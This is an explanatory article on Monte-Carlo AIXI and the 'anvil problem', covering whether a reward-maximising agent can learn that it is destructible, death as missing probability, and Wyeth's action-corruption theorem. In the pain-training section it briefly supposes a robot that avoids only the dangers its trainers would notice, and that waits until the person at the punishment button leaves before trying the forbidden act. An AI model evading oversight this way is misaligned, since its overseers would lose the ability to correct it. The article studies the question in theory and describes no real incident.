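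MC-AIXI chose playout actions with a random-number generator, not by predicting what the agent would do. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* also reports a preliminary experiment that did predict actions. It replaced the random playouts with a separate context-tree predictor trained on ρUCT's own choices, which clearly improved results in a maze. This predictor only guided the search, and the world model still took each action as given.

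Infotheory, an open-source library that includes MC-AIXI, handles action bits and percept bits with separate functions. In Docs.rs' *infotheory 1.1.1*, simulated action bits go to `update_history`, which records them. For a percept bit, the program calls `predict_one` to get a probability, draws the bit, and calls `update` to learn from it. The library can replace the context trees with other predictors, including neural language models. However, its general interface returns an error for a predictor based on the compression program ZPAQ, because that predictor lacks the "reversible action conditioning" the method requires.

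### Results in small games

The paper tested MC-AIXI on nine small problems. Most have a known best strategy, but the agent had to learn the rules from experience. In Tiger, for example, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door and earns 10 for opening the right one. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and gives the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger the agent must also stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting. For eight of the nine problems, the table below gives the settings and the resources the agent needed to play at or near the optimum.

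| Problem | Tree depth $D$ (bits) | Horizon $m$ (cycles) | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
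| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared. Replacing its search tree with a simpler planner, which tries each first action and then plays randomly, barely changed most results, but the average reward in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97 per cycle. "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests that the test problems were too modest to need much planning.

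The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent received 16 bits about nearby walls, visible ghosts, the sight and smell of food, and whether a power pill was active, plus 8 bits of reward, but it couldn't see the maze. With $D=96$, a horizon of four cycles and 500 simulations per decision, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* describes it as unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

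Researchers have continued to build on the method, though these results are now of historical interest. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps the planner but lets the trees branch on logical statements about the history instead of only its latest bits. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) extends that agent so that these statements can change after learning has begun. AIXIjs, a browser demonstration that also includes an example of wireheading, has a page called *Monte Carlo AIXI* that combines ρUCT with a mixture over small grid worlds.

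In 2026 Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI with a version of their agent, AIQI, on three of the original problems. AIQI also uses context trees but predicts its future reward directly, without simulation. It did better for the same running time, although MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with far more computation. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) found that Infotheory's version of AIQI ran five to ten times faster than Infotheory's version of MC-AIXI. AIQI still treats actions as context, and its trees learn only from the bits that encode future reward.

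### The five assumptions in the code

The planner's loop builds in the fixed-policy assumption. In the planner code on Docs.rs, every simulated cycle offers the full set of actions, and a simulation ends only when it reaches the planning horizon. The context trees may learn that actions have stopped making a difference, but no simulated event can remove the planner or take away one of its choices. The assumption is false even for an undamaged agent, which explores while it is learning by taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$ in cycle $t$. With the paper's settings for Pac-Man, that probability is still about 37% after 100,000 cycles, yet the planner evaluates each move as if it will control all the later ones.

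The agent passes only the number of its chosen action to the simulated world. The program has no variable for the processor that runs its 25,000 simulations or for the heat they produce. In the other direction, only percepts are supposed to change the context trees. But if a memory fault flips one bit of a counter and turns a 2 into 1,026, the leaf's estimate changes as much as it would after 1,024 further percepts, and the agent cannot distinguish the fault from experience.

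The last few bits of each percept encode the reward. The trees predict these bits as they do any others, and the planner converts them into a number and adds that number to the total regardless of what caused the reward.

Neither the simulated world nor, in these experiments, the test world penalizes the agent for using computation or memory. Listening for the tiger loses the agent 1 point, but 10.6 seconds of planning loses it none, because the environment doesn't change while the agent plans. In Pac-Man the context trees can gain up to 2,580 nodes per cycle, although they actually grow much more slowly. The computer used in the experiments had 24 gigabytes of memory. If the trees had filled it, the program could have failed, even though no simulated future included that possibility.

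### Damage that shows up too late

A context tree of depth $D$ gives the same prediction for any two histories that end in the same $D$ bits. If one history contains a harmful action and the other a harmless one, both more than $D$ bits ago, and everything since has looked the same, then both histories lead to the same leaf. The model must therefore give the harm the same probability in both cases. More data improves the estimate in that leaf but cannot produce separate estimates for the two histories.

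In Pac-Man each cycle adds 26 bits, so a depth of 96 bits includes the action taken three cycles earlier but not the one before it. This happens to match the planning horizon of four cycles, which includes the current one. An earlier version of the experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), used a depth of 64 bits and a horizon of eight cycles. The planner looked seven cycles ahead, but the model could connect an action directly to percepts at most two cycles later.

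Suppose a robot earns an extra point whenever it skips oiling its motor. The motor seizes ten cycles after a skipped oiling, but the robot's context trees cover only the last three cycles. If a mechanic repairs the motor each time, the robot can learn how often it seizes, but the breakdowns will seem unrelated to its actions, so it will keep skipping the oil.

A visible trace can overcome the limit. If an oil light comes on at once and stays on, every later percept includes it, so the trees can learn that skipping the oil turns on the light and that the light precedes a breakdown. The planner can connect the two steps if its horizon is long enough. Logical statements about the whole history, such as "the robot has skipped an oiling since the last repair", could also help if someone supplies the right one or an algorithm finds it. But these statements describe only actions and percepts, which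 don't include wear in the robot's own memory chips unless a sensor reports it.

### When the guarantees hold

The paper proves that MC-AIXI's model learns well if the environment is *n-Markov*, meaning the next percept depends only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles, and *stationary*, meaning the same recent history always gives the same probabilities. If the trees are deep enough to cover those $n$ cycles, the expected total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

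Proving that the agent's average reward also approaches the best possible requires a third condition, that the environment is *ergodic*. An environment is ergodic if there is some policy under which every possible stretch of $n$ cycles keeps recurring forever, which informally means that the agent can recover from any mistake.

Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem does not exactly describe the program. The theorem covers a countable set of environments and an agent that plans to the end of its life, whereas MC-AIXI's trees allow a continuous range of probabilities and its planner looks only a few cycles ahead. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* acknowledges that its argument "isn't completely rigorous" on the first point. MC-AIXI adds random exploration to make up for the short horizon.

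Irreversible damage breaks the third condition. Once a robot has burned out its only motor, no policy can return it to histories in which the motor runs. The guarantee about predictions may still hold, because it doesn't require ergodicity. If the damage is visible and the world follows the same rules as before, the robot can learn to predict its new situation almost perfectly while earning no reward.

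Damage to the computer itself is worse, because both guarantees assume that the algorithm keeps running with its counts intact. None of the nine test problems includes such damage. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the agent loses 50 points and the game restarts with the context trees undamaged. The agent starts with no knowledge of ghosts and learns to run from them by getting caught.

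## The anvil problem: can the agent learn that it can be destroyed?

MC-AIXI could learn about the ghosts in Pac-Man by getting caught because each loss left its program intact. A robot that crushes its own processor can't learn from the experience, so it would have to learn about that danger in some other way. The anvil problem is the question of whether an agent like AIXI could do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, raised the problem in a blog comment replying to the idea that AIXItl would be a working AI given enough computing time. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, quotes his prediction that AIXI and AIXItl will both at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. AIXI has no idle curiosity, but Yudkowsky had in mind an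 agent testing a hypothesis that the anvil brings a reward.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops the complaint in a long dialogue. Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, proposes remedies, and Rob B, who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger, explains why he thinks each would fail. Readers, including several AIXI researchers, argued back in the comments.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

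1. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes which percepts follow which actions. None describes the agent's own choosing as something that can stop.
2. Evidence changes the weights of these hypotheses but never adds a new one.
3. No evidence can therefore teach the agent that it is mortal.
4. The agent may therefore perform a lethal act if a hypothesis with enough weight promises a reward for it.

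The word "may" makes this conclusion weaker than Yudkowsky's prediction. An agent that expects no benefit from dropping an anvil on itself has no reason to do so, whether or not it believes the anvil would destroy it.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 0.5 points per step. An anvil hangs above its processor, and the robot can release it now or leave it alone. One hypothesis, with weight 0.3, predicts a reward of 1 per step after the anvil falls. The other hypotheses, with total weight 0.7, predict no change. Leaving the anvil alone has an expected value of 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. Dropping it has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points, so the robot drops it and destroys itself.

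Now suppose that another hypothesis predicts zero reward forever after the anvil falls, and that its weight $w$ comes out of the 0.7. Dropping the anvil is then worth

$$0.3\times 10+(0.7-w)\times 5+w\times 0 \;=\; 6.5-5w$$

When $w$ exceeds 0.3, this is less than 5, so the robot leaves the anvil alone. To do this, it needs only a strong enough expectation of zeros, not a concept of death.

The threshold depends on how much reward the robot already earns. If it earns 0.9 per step, $w$ needs to exceed only about 0.03. If it earns 0.1 per step, $w$ would have to exceed 2.7, but a weight can't exceed 1, so the robot drops the anvil whatever probability it assigns to the zeros.

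AIXItl compares the same values indirectly. If ξ has these weights, a policy program that drops the anvil can validly report a value of at most $6.5-5w$, and one that leaves it alone can validly report at most 5. MC-AIXI has another problem because it explores by acting at random. If one of its four actions in Pac-Man released an anvil, then after 100,000 cycles it would still take that action by chance in about 9% of cycles, even if its model predicted disaster.

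Apart from such accidents, the dispute is about whether experience can raise $w$ far enough.

### Hypotheses that work like death

The first step of the argument restates the fixed-policy assumption, and it is literally true of AIXI's equation. But planning depends only on the rewards that follow an action. After the anvil falls, an environment program can ignore everything the agent does and return a black image and a reward of 0 at every step. Bensinger published comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers. One saw no real distinction between this and having no more observations, and added that calling some of these scenarios "death" is a bit arbitrary.

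In reply to a similar objection, Bensinger argued that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every *indexical* one, meaning a hypothesis about which part of the world is oneself. AIXI can model a laboratory containing a computer that understands its own circuits, but it cannot add "and that computer is me". In the anvil example, this missing hypothesis doesn't affect the calculation once $w$ has a value. It could affect how $w$ gets its value, because the agent would need it to treat a fact about computers as a fact about its own future.

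### Death as missing probability

AIXI also has a more direct way to represent its end, because its beliefs form a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability missing from the next percepts as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h_{<t}$ and an action $a_t$, the estimate is

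$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)\;=\;1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If a program assigns probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, the chance of death in that step is 0.2. Death here means that no percept arrives. The agent then takes no further actions, because its policy needs a percept before it can choose again.

Martin and colleagues proved that an agent maximising its expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. The proof assigns the missing probability to a special "death percept" with zero reward. The new terms in the expected value are multiplied by zero, so every policy has the same value as before.

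The standard mixture already includes programs that stop producing percepts, and Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue that such a program could be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations. Rob B is therefore wrong to claim that AIXI implicitly knows death can't happen. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, instead model mortality by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code.

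The value of a future that ends early depends on the version of AIXI. Suppose a program gives 1 point per step for seven steps and then stops, and the horizon is ten steps. If the agent calculates value step by step, the program contributes 7 points multiplied by its weight. Hutter's original equation includes only programs that produce all ten percepts, so the same program contributes nothing. MC-AIXI's percept probabilities always add up to one, so it can't represent death as missing probability, only as a long run of poor rewards.

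### Subtracting one point from every reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses the same amount. If the agent can die, plans can lose different amounts, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from.

Suppose, for example, that $w = 0.5$ for the robot beside the anvil, so it is fairly sure that the anvil would end its rewards.

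| How rewards and death work | Value of leaving the anvil alone | Value of dropping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from 0 to 1, death worth 0 | 5 | 4 | Leave it |
| Rewards from −1 to 0, death as ten percepts with a reward of −1 | −5 | −6 | Leave it |
| Rewards from −1 to 0, death as an end to percepts | −5 | −1 | Drop it |

Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward also lowers the reward for death if death is modelled as a sequence of ordinary percepts. But if death is modelled as missing probability, its value stays at 0, which was the lowest possible reward before the subtraction and is the highest afterwards.

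Martin and colleagues proved two results about AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way. They also warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard.

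The result means that adding the possibility of death to the hypothesis class is not enough to make an agent careful. The designer must also choose the reward scale so that death is a bad outcome.

### Survival makes the agent more confident

Suppose an environment kills the agent with a probability of 10% at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent considers two hypotheses that agree about every percept, except that one includes this risk and the other does not. It initially gives each a weight of 1/2.

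The agent survives each step with probability 0.9 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one. After ten steps the risky hypothesis has about 26% of the weight, and the agent estimates its chance of dying in the next step at 2.6%. After fifty steps the estimate is 0.05%. The true risk is still 10%, but only the agent's death could have been evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent could not have learned from it.

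Martin and colleagues proved a general version, which compares any risky environment with a safe counterpart that rescales its percept probabilities to add up to one. No history can raise the risky environment's weight relative to its safe counterpart's, and every real risk the agent survives lowers it. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of dying in the next step goes to zero along the history it experiences.

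This supports part of the anvil argument. Experience can never favour the hypothesis that an agent will die over an otherwise identical one in which it survives. However, the result applies only to dangers the agent has faced. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. An AIXI that never jumps sees nothing that distinguishes a deadly cliff from a harmless one, so it may go on believing that the jump would kill it. If $w$ starts above 0.3 for the robot beside the anvil, years of leaving the anvil alone need not reduce $w$.

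### Does a mortal world need a longer program?

If experience can't separate two such hypotheses, their initial weights decide between them, and those depend on the lengths of the programs.

Rob B argues that for every program that reproduces the agent's history and then stops when the agent dies, there is a shorter one that reproduces the same history and carries on, because an instruction for stopping takes extra bits. Xia replies with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for which an obvious continuation is 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B answers that a robot's history will be a complicated mixture of good and bad experiences in which every earlier run of zeros came to an end, not a countdown. He compares the robot to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast but has little reason to expect another attempt to end the universe.

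Cyan, a commenter and statistician, had the opposite intuition. A program that describes how matter behaves already predicts what an anvil does to a circuit board. It would need a special rule for that circuit board to predict normal experiences after the crash, and the rule would make the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program in AIXI's mixture already treats that part of the world as special, because the agent's percepts and actions pass through it.

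A program that simulates the whole laboratory needs extra code to serve as a hypothesis for AIXI. This code puts the agent's actions on the wire to the motors and reads percepts from the wires to the camera and reward sensor. If the anvil crushes the camera and reward sensor, the program predicts a black image and no reward, so the robot has a reason to protect them. If the anvil crushes only the processor, the extra code keeps putting actions on the motor wire, because in this program the actions never came from the processor. The robot would therefore protect its sensors and motors but treat its processor as useless weight.

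This fault is narrower and more plausible than an inability to learn about destruction. Bensinger made a similar point about an AIXI that discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own actions. He expected AIXI to treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and therefore to experiment on it less carefully than on something it considered to be itself.

Small differences in program length can decide whether the robot drops the anvil. Suppose one program predicts no change and another predicts zero reward forever, and the two share the weight of 0.7. If they are equally long, each gets 0.35 and the robot leaves the anvil alone. If the zero-reward program is one bit longer, it gets about 0.23 and the robot drops the anvil. If it is ten bits longer, it gets less than 0.001. These lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, which can easily shift the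 comparison by more than a bit. The extra length of a stopping instruction therefore can't settle the matter without a calculation for a particular machine, and neither side provided one.

Xia also suggests that AIXI could adopt the predictions of programs in its mixture that simulate human scientists, who understand brain damage. Rob B replies that AIXI would rely on such a program only if it had predicted the agent's percepts better than its rivals. Before the anvil falls, a rival program that agrees with the simulated scientist about the past but predicts that the agent will survive fits the percepts equally well.

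### Pain and careful training

In Hutter's framework a person can reward the agent by pressing a button, so Xia suggests lowering the reward whenever the agent approaches something dangerous. It would learn to keep away from anvils and volcanoes without understanding why, as a child learns from pain.

Rob B objects that some dangers give no warning. A trainer could punish a robot for going near any cliff, but that would not help a robot whose job is to rescue climbers. The robot would also learn to predict what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expected them to overlook an unusual threat, it would have no reason to avoid that threat. If it noticed that punishments came only when someone's hand was near the punishment button, it might wait for the person to leave and then try the cliff.

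The size and duration of the punishment are also a problem. Rob B thinks the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, which is 10 points for the robot with ten steps left. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, taking away that much requires a reward of 0 in every remaining step. Training would then have to teach the agent the zero-reward hypothesis itself, but real punishments end, so each one is also evidence that bad periods pass. If punishments were unbounded, extremely unlikely hypotheses about enormous punishments could dominate every decision.

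Xia proposes starting the agent in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if it loses its body. Rob B replies that the false belief could distort the agent's other predictions. If the belief didn't distort them, the agent might eventually work out that the hell was just a room its makers had put it in.

A more sensible proposal is to let the agent experience minor damage. Xia imagines trainers putting a magnet on a fuse and letting the robot see that its right arm slows down. After many such lessons, the robot could learn how changes to its hardware affect what it can do. Rob B objects that the robot would learn little if the tampering also erased its memory of the event. Another problem is that if the lessons carry a real risk of destroying the robot, each one it survives makes it more confident of surviving the next. The lessons can still raise $w$ if greater damage regularly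 brings lower rewards, because the robot can extend that pattern to the damage an anvil would do.

Itaibn0 described a favourable case, in which a single agent runs on several machines that share data, each in a different city. Whenever someone destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could reasonably predict that losing the last machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. But each loss is more like a broken camera and motor than a broken processor, because the remaining machines still choose the agent's actions.

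Training of this kind might well be good enough for a robot in a familiar workshop. One commenter argued this by comparing the training to human pain, which is imperfect but keeps most people from doing fatally stupid things. Bensinger answered that young children also need adults to watch them, and that an agent that depended on supervision would have trouble outperforming its supervisors.

### Watching itself and other machines

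Xia suggests that the robot could get detailed data about its own memory from a scanner that passes over its transistors and reports their states as percepts. Rob B replies that the robot could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still assume that its next action will follow from an undamaged memory, because AIXI's equation includes that assumption whatever the percepts are.

People learn about death mostly from what happens to others. Rob B can watch another person suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about his own brain, because he considers himself one mind among many. He argues that AIXI has no reason to put itself in the same category as the machines it observes.

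A commenter called matheist proposed an experiment to test whether AIXItl can learn that it can be destroyed. Several AIXItl robots share a room with mirrors, and each reads the others' observations and rewards through a cable. After some years, a robot might find that the shortest explanation of its data treats every robot in the room alike, including the one in the mirror. The experimenter then drops an anvil on one of the robots. The others would receive garbage through the cable from the broken robot and might conclude that an anvil would do the same to their own percepts.

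Another commenter objected to an earlier version of the proposal because destroying one robot does not stop another's percepts. That is true, but the experiment only requires the robots to learn that anvils are followed by garbage and poor rewards, and to apply this to themselves. Rob B also argues that AIXItl can't hold a hypothesis as large as another AIXItl. This is a limit on the bounded mixture, not on AIXItl. In any case, a robot doesn't need a complete model of another robot to predict that a crushed one will stop working.

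Hutter expects ordinary observation to be enough for AIXI to learn about its own hardware. Wyeth, who discussed the problem with him, summarised Hutter's view in a comment under Bensinger's dialogue. In this view, a robot with a camera can see the results of its own actions, just as a person writing on paper can see the hand holding the pen. AIXI doesn't try to explain its action bits, but it does try to explain what the camera shows, so it will form a model of its hardware. But Wyeth added that the model might leave out the part of the machine that produces and stores the actions.

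That part is the processor, which the anvil would destroy. Hutter's reply is persuasive for arms, cameras and batteries, whose failure changes what the robot sees, but less so for the processor, which AIXI assumes will work. Wyeth later proposed a fix in which the agent compares the actions it would have chosen with those it sees carried out.

### Ignorance and inability

One of the anonymous researchers pointed out, in discussing the anvil, that any learner can die from something it has never encountered. Cyan added that his own children would have been maimed or killed by similar mistakes if their parents hadn't watched them. If the anvil problem were only that AIXI might not know about anvils yet, the criticism wouldn't be specific to AIXI.

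Bensinger distinguishes errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a bad prior. AIXI is supposed to make only the first kind. In practice, one can test for the difference by giving the agent more relevant data and seeing whether its choice changes.

Three hypothetical robots stand beside the same anvil, each with ten steps left and a reward of 0.5 per step. All of them watch films in which an anvil crushes a similar machine, which then stops working. The uninformed robot initially gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it will receive zero reward forever, and thinks such a film is twice as likely if that hypothesis is true. The robot without the hypothesis gives it no weight. The isolated robot also gives it a weight of 0.1, but thinks films about other machines are irrelevant to its own future. Each robot initially gives a weight of 0.3 to the hypothesis that it will receive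 a reward of 1 per step, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that its reward will not change.

| Robot | Value of dropping the anvil before any film | After one film | After two films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Without the hypothesis | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Isolated | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Leaving the anvil alone is worth 5 points, so the uninformed robot switches to that choice after the second film. The other two robots would still drop the anvil after a thousand films.

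Yudkowsky's original complaint describes the robot without the hypothesis. AIXI differs from that robot because its mixture includes programs that stop and programs that give no reward after the anvil falls. Hutter and the anonymous researchers expect AIXI to behave like the uninformed robot. Bensinger expects it to behave more like the isolated robot, but he conceded to Cyan that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a conception of death.

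Whether AIXI can learn from films of damaged machines that an anvil could damage it may depend on which part the anvil hits. Films of broken cameras and motors should change its predictions about its own camera and motors, since these parts affect its percepts in every plausible program. Films of broken processors would help only if AIXI gave enough weight to programs in which its actions stop having any effect once its processor breaks.

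Rob B wants to replace the mixture with hypotheses that each describe a complete physical world and include a guess about which events there are the agent's own experiences. He calls these guesses *bridge hypotheses*. An agent that could revise them might learn from the films that its experiences depend on a particular processor. Xia objects that no one has shown mathematically that this would work better, and Rob B agrees that the worry is reasonable.

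## Learning from tampering with the agent's actions

Wyeth's fix grew out of a disagreement with Hutter, who insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. Hutter argued that people have historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. Wyeth was less sure, because people also have evidence against that belief. An electrode in the brain changes a patient's behaviour, which suggests that thinking is physical. They disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn the same lesson from electrodes in its own hardware, until they found that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions agree unless interference takes AIXI off-policy, into histories that contain actions it would not have chosen.

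### Two ways to continue after a changed action

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. Histories that this policy never produces add nothing to its expected reward, so the definition does not specify what AIXI does in them. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge in a footnote that an optimal policy may ignore the usual equation off-policy.

An electrode creates such a history when it changes AIXI's chosen action and the changed action is both recorded and sent to the motors. Let $a'_{<t}$ be the recorded actions before step $t$, and $e_{<t}$ the percepts.

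The *accepting version* of AIXI takes the record as given and plans the best continuation from there:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}(a'_{<t},e_{<t}) \;:=\; \text{the first action of}\;\arg\max_{\pi} V_{\xi}^{\pi}(a'_{<t},e_{<t})$$

Wyeth compares the agent to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person can learn about the game's rules from the friend's bad moves only by seeing their effects on the screen.

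The *recomputing version* ignores the recorded actions. It works out from the percepts alone what it would have chosen at each step:

$$a^*_t(e) \;:=\; \pi_{\mathrm{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*_{<t}(e),\,e_{<t}\bigr), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{off}}(a'_{<t},e_{<t}) \;:=\; a^*_t(e)$$

The first choice, $a^*_1$, depends on no earlier actions or percepts. Each later choice depends on the recomputed choices and the percepts before it. The calculation needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, or the recomputed choices could differ from the original ones. At step $t$ it takes about $t$ times as long as AIXI's usual calculation. It is no harder in principle, because an agent that accepts any action within ε of the best is still limit computable.

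Wyeth suspects that people resemble the recomputing version. A person hears the words she says and sees her hand pick up a cup, but these are percepts. She may have no separate record of the decisions behind them and may instead reconstruct those decisions afterwards. He concedes that the argument is far from rigorous.

### A lamp that reverses the robot's choices

Suppose a robot turns left or right at each step. It earns 1 point for turning right and nothing for turning left. The robot can see a lamp before each turn. Whenever the lamp is lit, a technician's device reverses the robot's choice before the choice reaches its memory and motors.

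The robot considers two environment programs. The first is 3 bits long and gives the point for choosing right, whether or not the lamp is lit. The second is 5 bits long and gives the point for choosing right when the lamp is off and left when it is lit. They have 4/5 and 1/5 of the total weight, so both versions of the robot begin by choosing right.

| Step | Lamp | Accepting version | Recomputing version |
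|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Chooses right, turns right, earns 1 | Chooses right, turns right, earns 1 |
| 2 | Lit | Chooses right, turns left, earns 0 | Chooses right, turns left, earns 0 |
| 3 | Off | Chooses right, turns right, earns 1 | Chooses right, turns right, earns 1 |
| 4 | Lit | Chooses right, turns left, earns 0 | Chooses left, turns right, earns 1 |

At step 2 the accepting version finds "left" in its record, followed by a reward of 0. The short program predicted this, but the long program is eliminated because it predicted a reward of 1. The robot is now certain that right always earns the point, so it will choose right whenever the lamp is lit and earn nothing each time.

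The recomputing version works out that it chose right at step 2. The short program is ruled out because it predicted a reward of 1 for that choice, and the long program remains. From then on, the robot chooses left when the lamp is lit, and the device turns this into a right turn. If the lamp is lit half the time, the recomputing version eventually earns 1 point per step, while the accepting version earns half a point.

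The accepting version is correct that turning right earns the point in the game, but it is wrong about how much control it has over which way it turns, and none of its hypotheses are about that control.

If the device sat between the memory and the motors, the record would contain the robot's original choice, and even the accepting version would learn to choose left. AIXI can therefore learn about a faulty motor wire under either definition. The definitions differ when the fault is in the part of the machine that produces and stores the actions, which is where Hutter's answer to the anvil problem was weakest.

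### The action-corruption theorem

Wyeth calls such interference "action corruption". He describes it with a function $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})$, the probability that the machine carries out $a'_t$ when the agent has chosen $a_t$. In the lamp example, $f$ gives probability 1 to the opposite turn when the lamp is lit and to the chosen turn when the lamp is off.

Corruption can belong to either side of the boundary. If it belongs to the agent, the result is a *corrupted policy*:

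$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t},e_{<t}) \;:=\; \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t},e_{<t})$$

If it belongs to the world, the result is an *extended environment*, which receives the chosen actions, corrupts them and passes them on to the original environment $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;:=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

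Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the probability of a history when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. Wyeth proved that

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(a'_{1:t},e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\mathrm{AIXI}}}\bigl(a^*_{1:t}(e),\,e_{1:t}\bigr)$$

Every sequence of percepts has the same probability whether someone tampers with the recomputing version in the ordinary world (left) or an untouched AIXI acts in a world that does the tampering (right).

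The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix the percepts and the actions carried out. The probability of this history is $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ multiplied by the probability that the corrupted policy produces each $a'_i$.
2. Replace each of those probabilities with its definition, a sum over the actions the agent might have chosen.
3. The recomputing version is deterministic and ignores the record, so it can have chosen only $a^*_i(e)$. Each sum shrinks to the single term $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a^*_i(e),e_{<i})$.
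4. Add up the results over all sequences $a'_{1:t}$. This gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t}(e))$ by definition. It equals the right-hand side of the theorem because AIXI, which is also deterministic, chooses $a^*$ with probability 1 when it receives these percepts.

The accepting version fails at step 3 because its choices depend on the recorded actions. Different values of $a'_{1:t}$ can therefore put different choices into $f$, which leaves no single sequence of chosen actions to use as the input to $\mu_f$.

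In the lamp example, suppose the lamp is off at the first step and a fair coin flip at each later step determines whether it is lit. The lamp pattern in the table, together with the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 1, has probability 1/8 on both sides of the equation.

The expected rewards on the two sides are also equal. Wyeth interprets this to mean that the recomputing version deals optimally with computable corruption. Like AIXI, it is optimal only on average. The same equation holds for any deterministic policy that recomputes its choices, including that of a robot that always chooses right and never learns about the lamp. The theorem lets us treat damage to the agent as an ordinary feature of the world, but learning about that damage still depends on AIXI's own ability to learn.

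Wyeth adds a corollary for an agent that can see itself, for example in a mirror. If each percept contains an image that shows the action carried out, only one sequence $a'_{1:t}$ fits the percepts. The sum on the left therefore has one term, and the equation applies to complete histories as well as to percepts. The accepting version cannot use the mirror to detect tampering, because the reflection always matches the record. The recomputing version can compare the reflection with the action it chose.

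### From electrodes to anvils

The robot learns about only one device from the lamp, so it must generalise to expect harm from an anvil that has never hit it. Wyeth imagines engineers who harmlessly tamper with the agent's processor and let the agent learn about the outside world before they give it powerful motors. The tampering follows the laws of physics, so an environment program that already contains those laws needs little extra code to describe how they affect the processor. Such programs should therefore gain weight, and they predict that a crushed processor will corrupt every later action.

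Suppose a program needs 10 bits for each kind of tampering it lists separately, or 35 bits for one general rule about disturbances to the processor. After three kinds of tampering, the list takes 30 bits, so it has 32 times the weight of the rule. After four kinds, the rule has 32 times the weight of the list, and after six, more than 33 million times. The rule also covers anvils, which are not on the list, and a program that made an exception for them would have to be longer.

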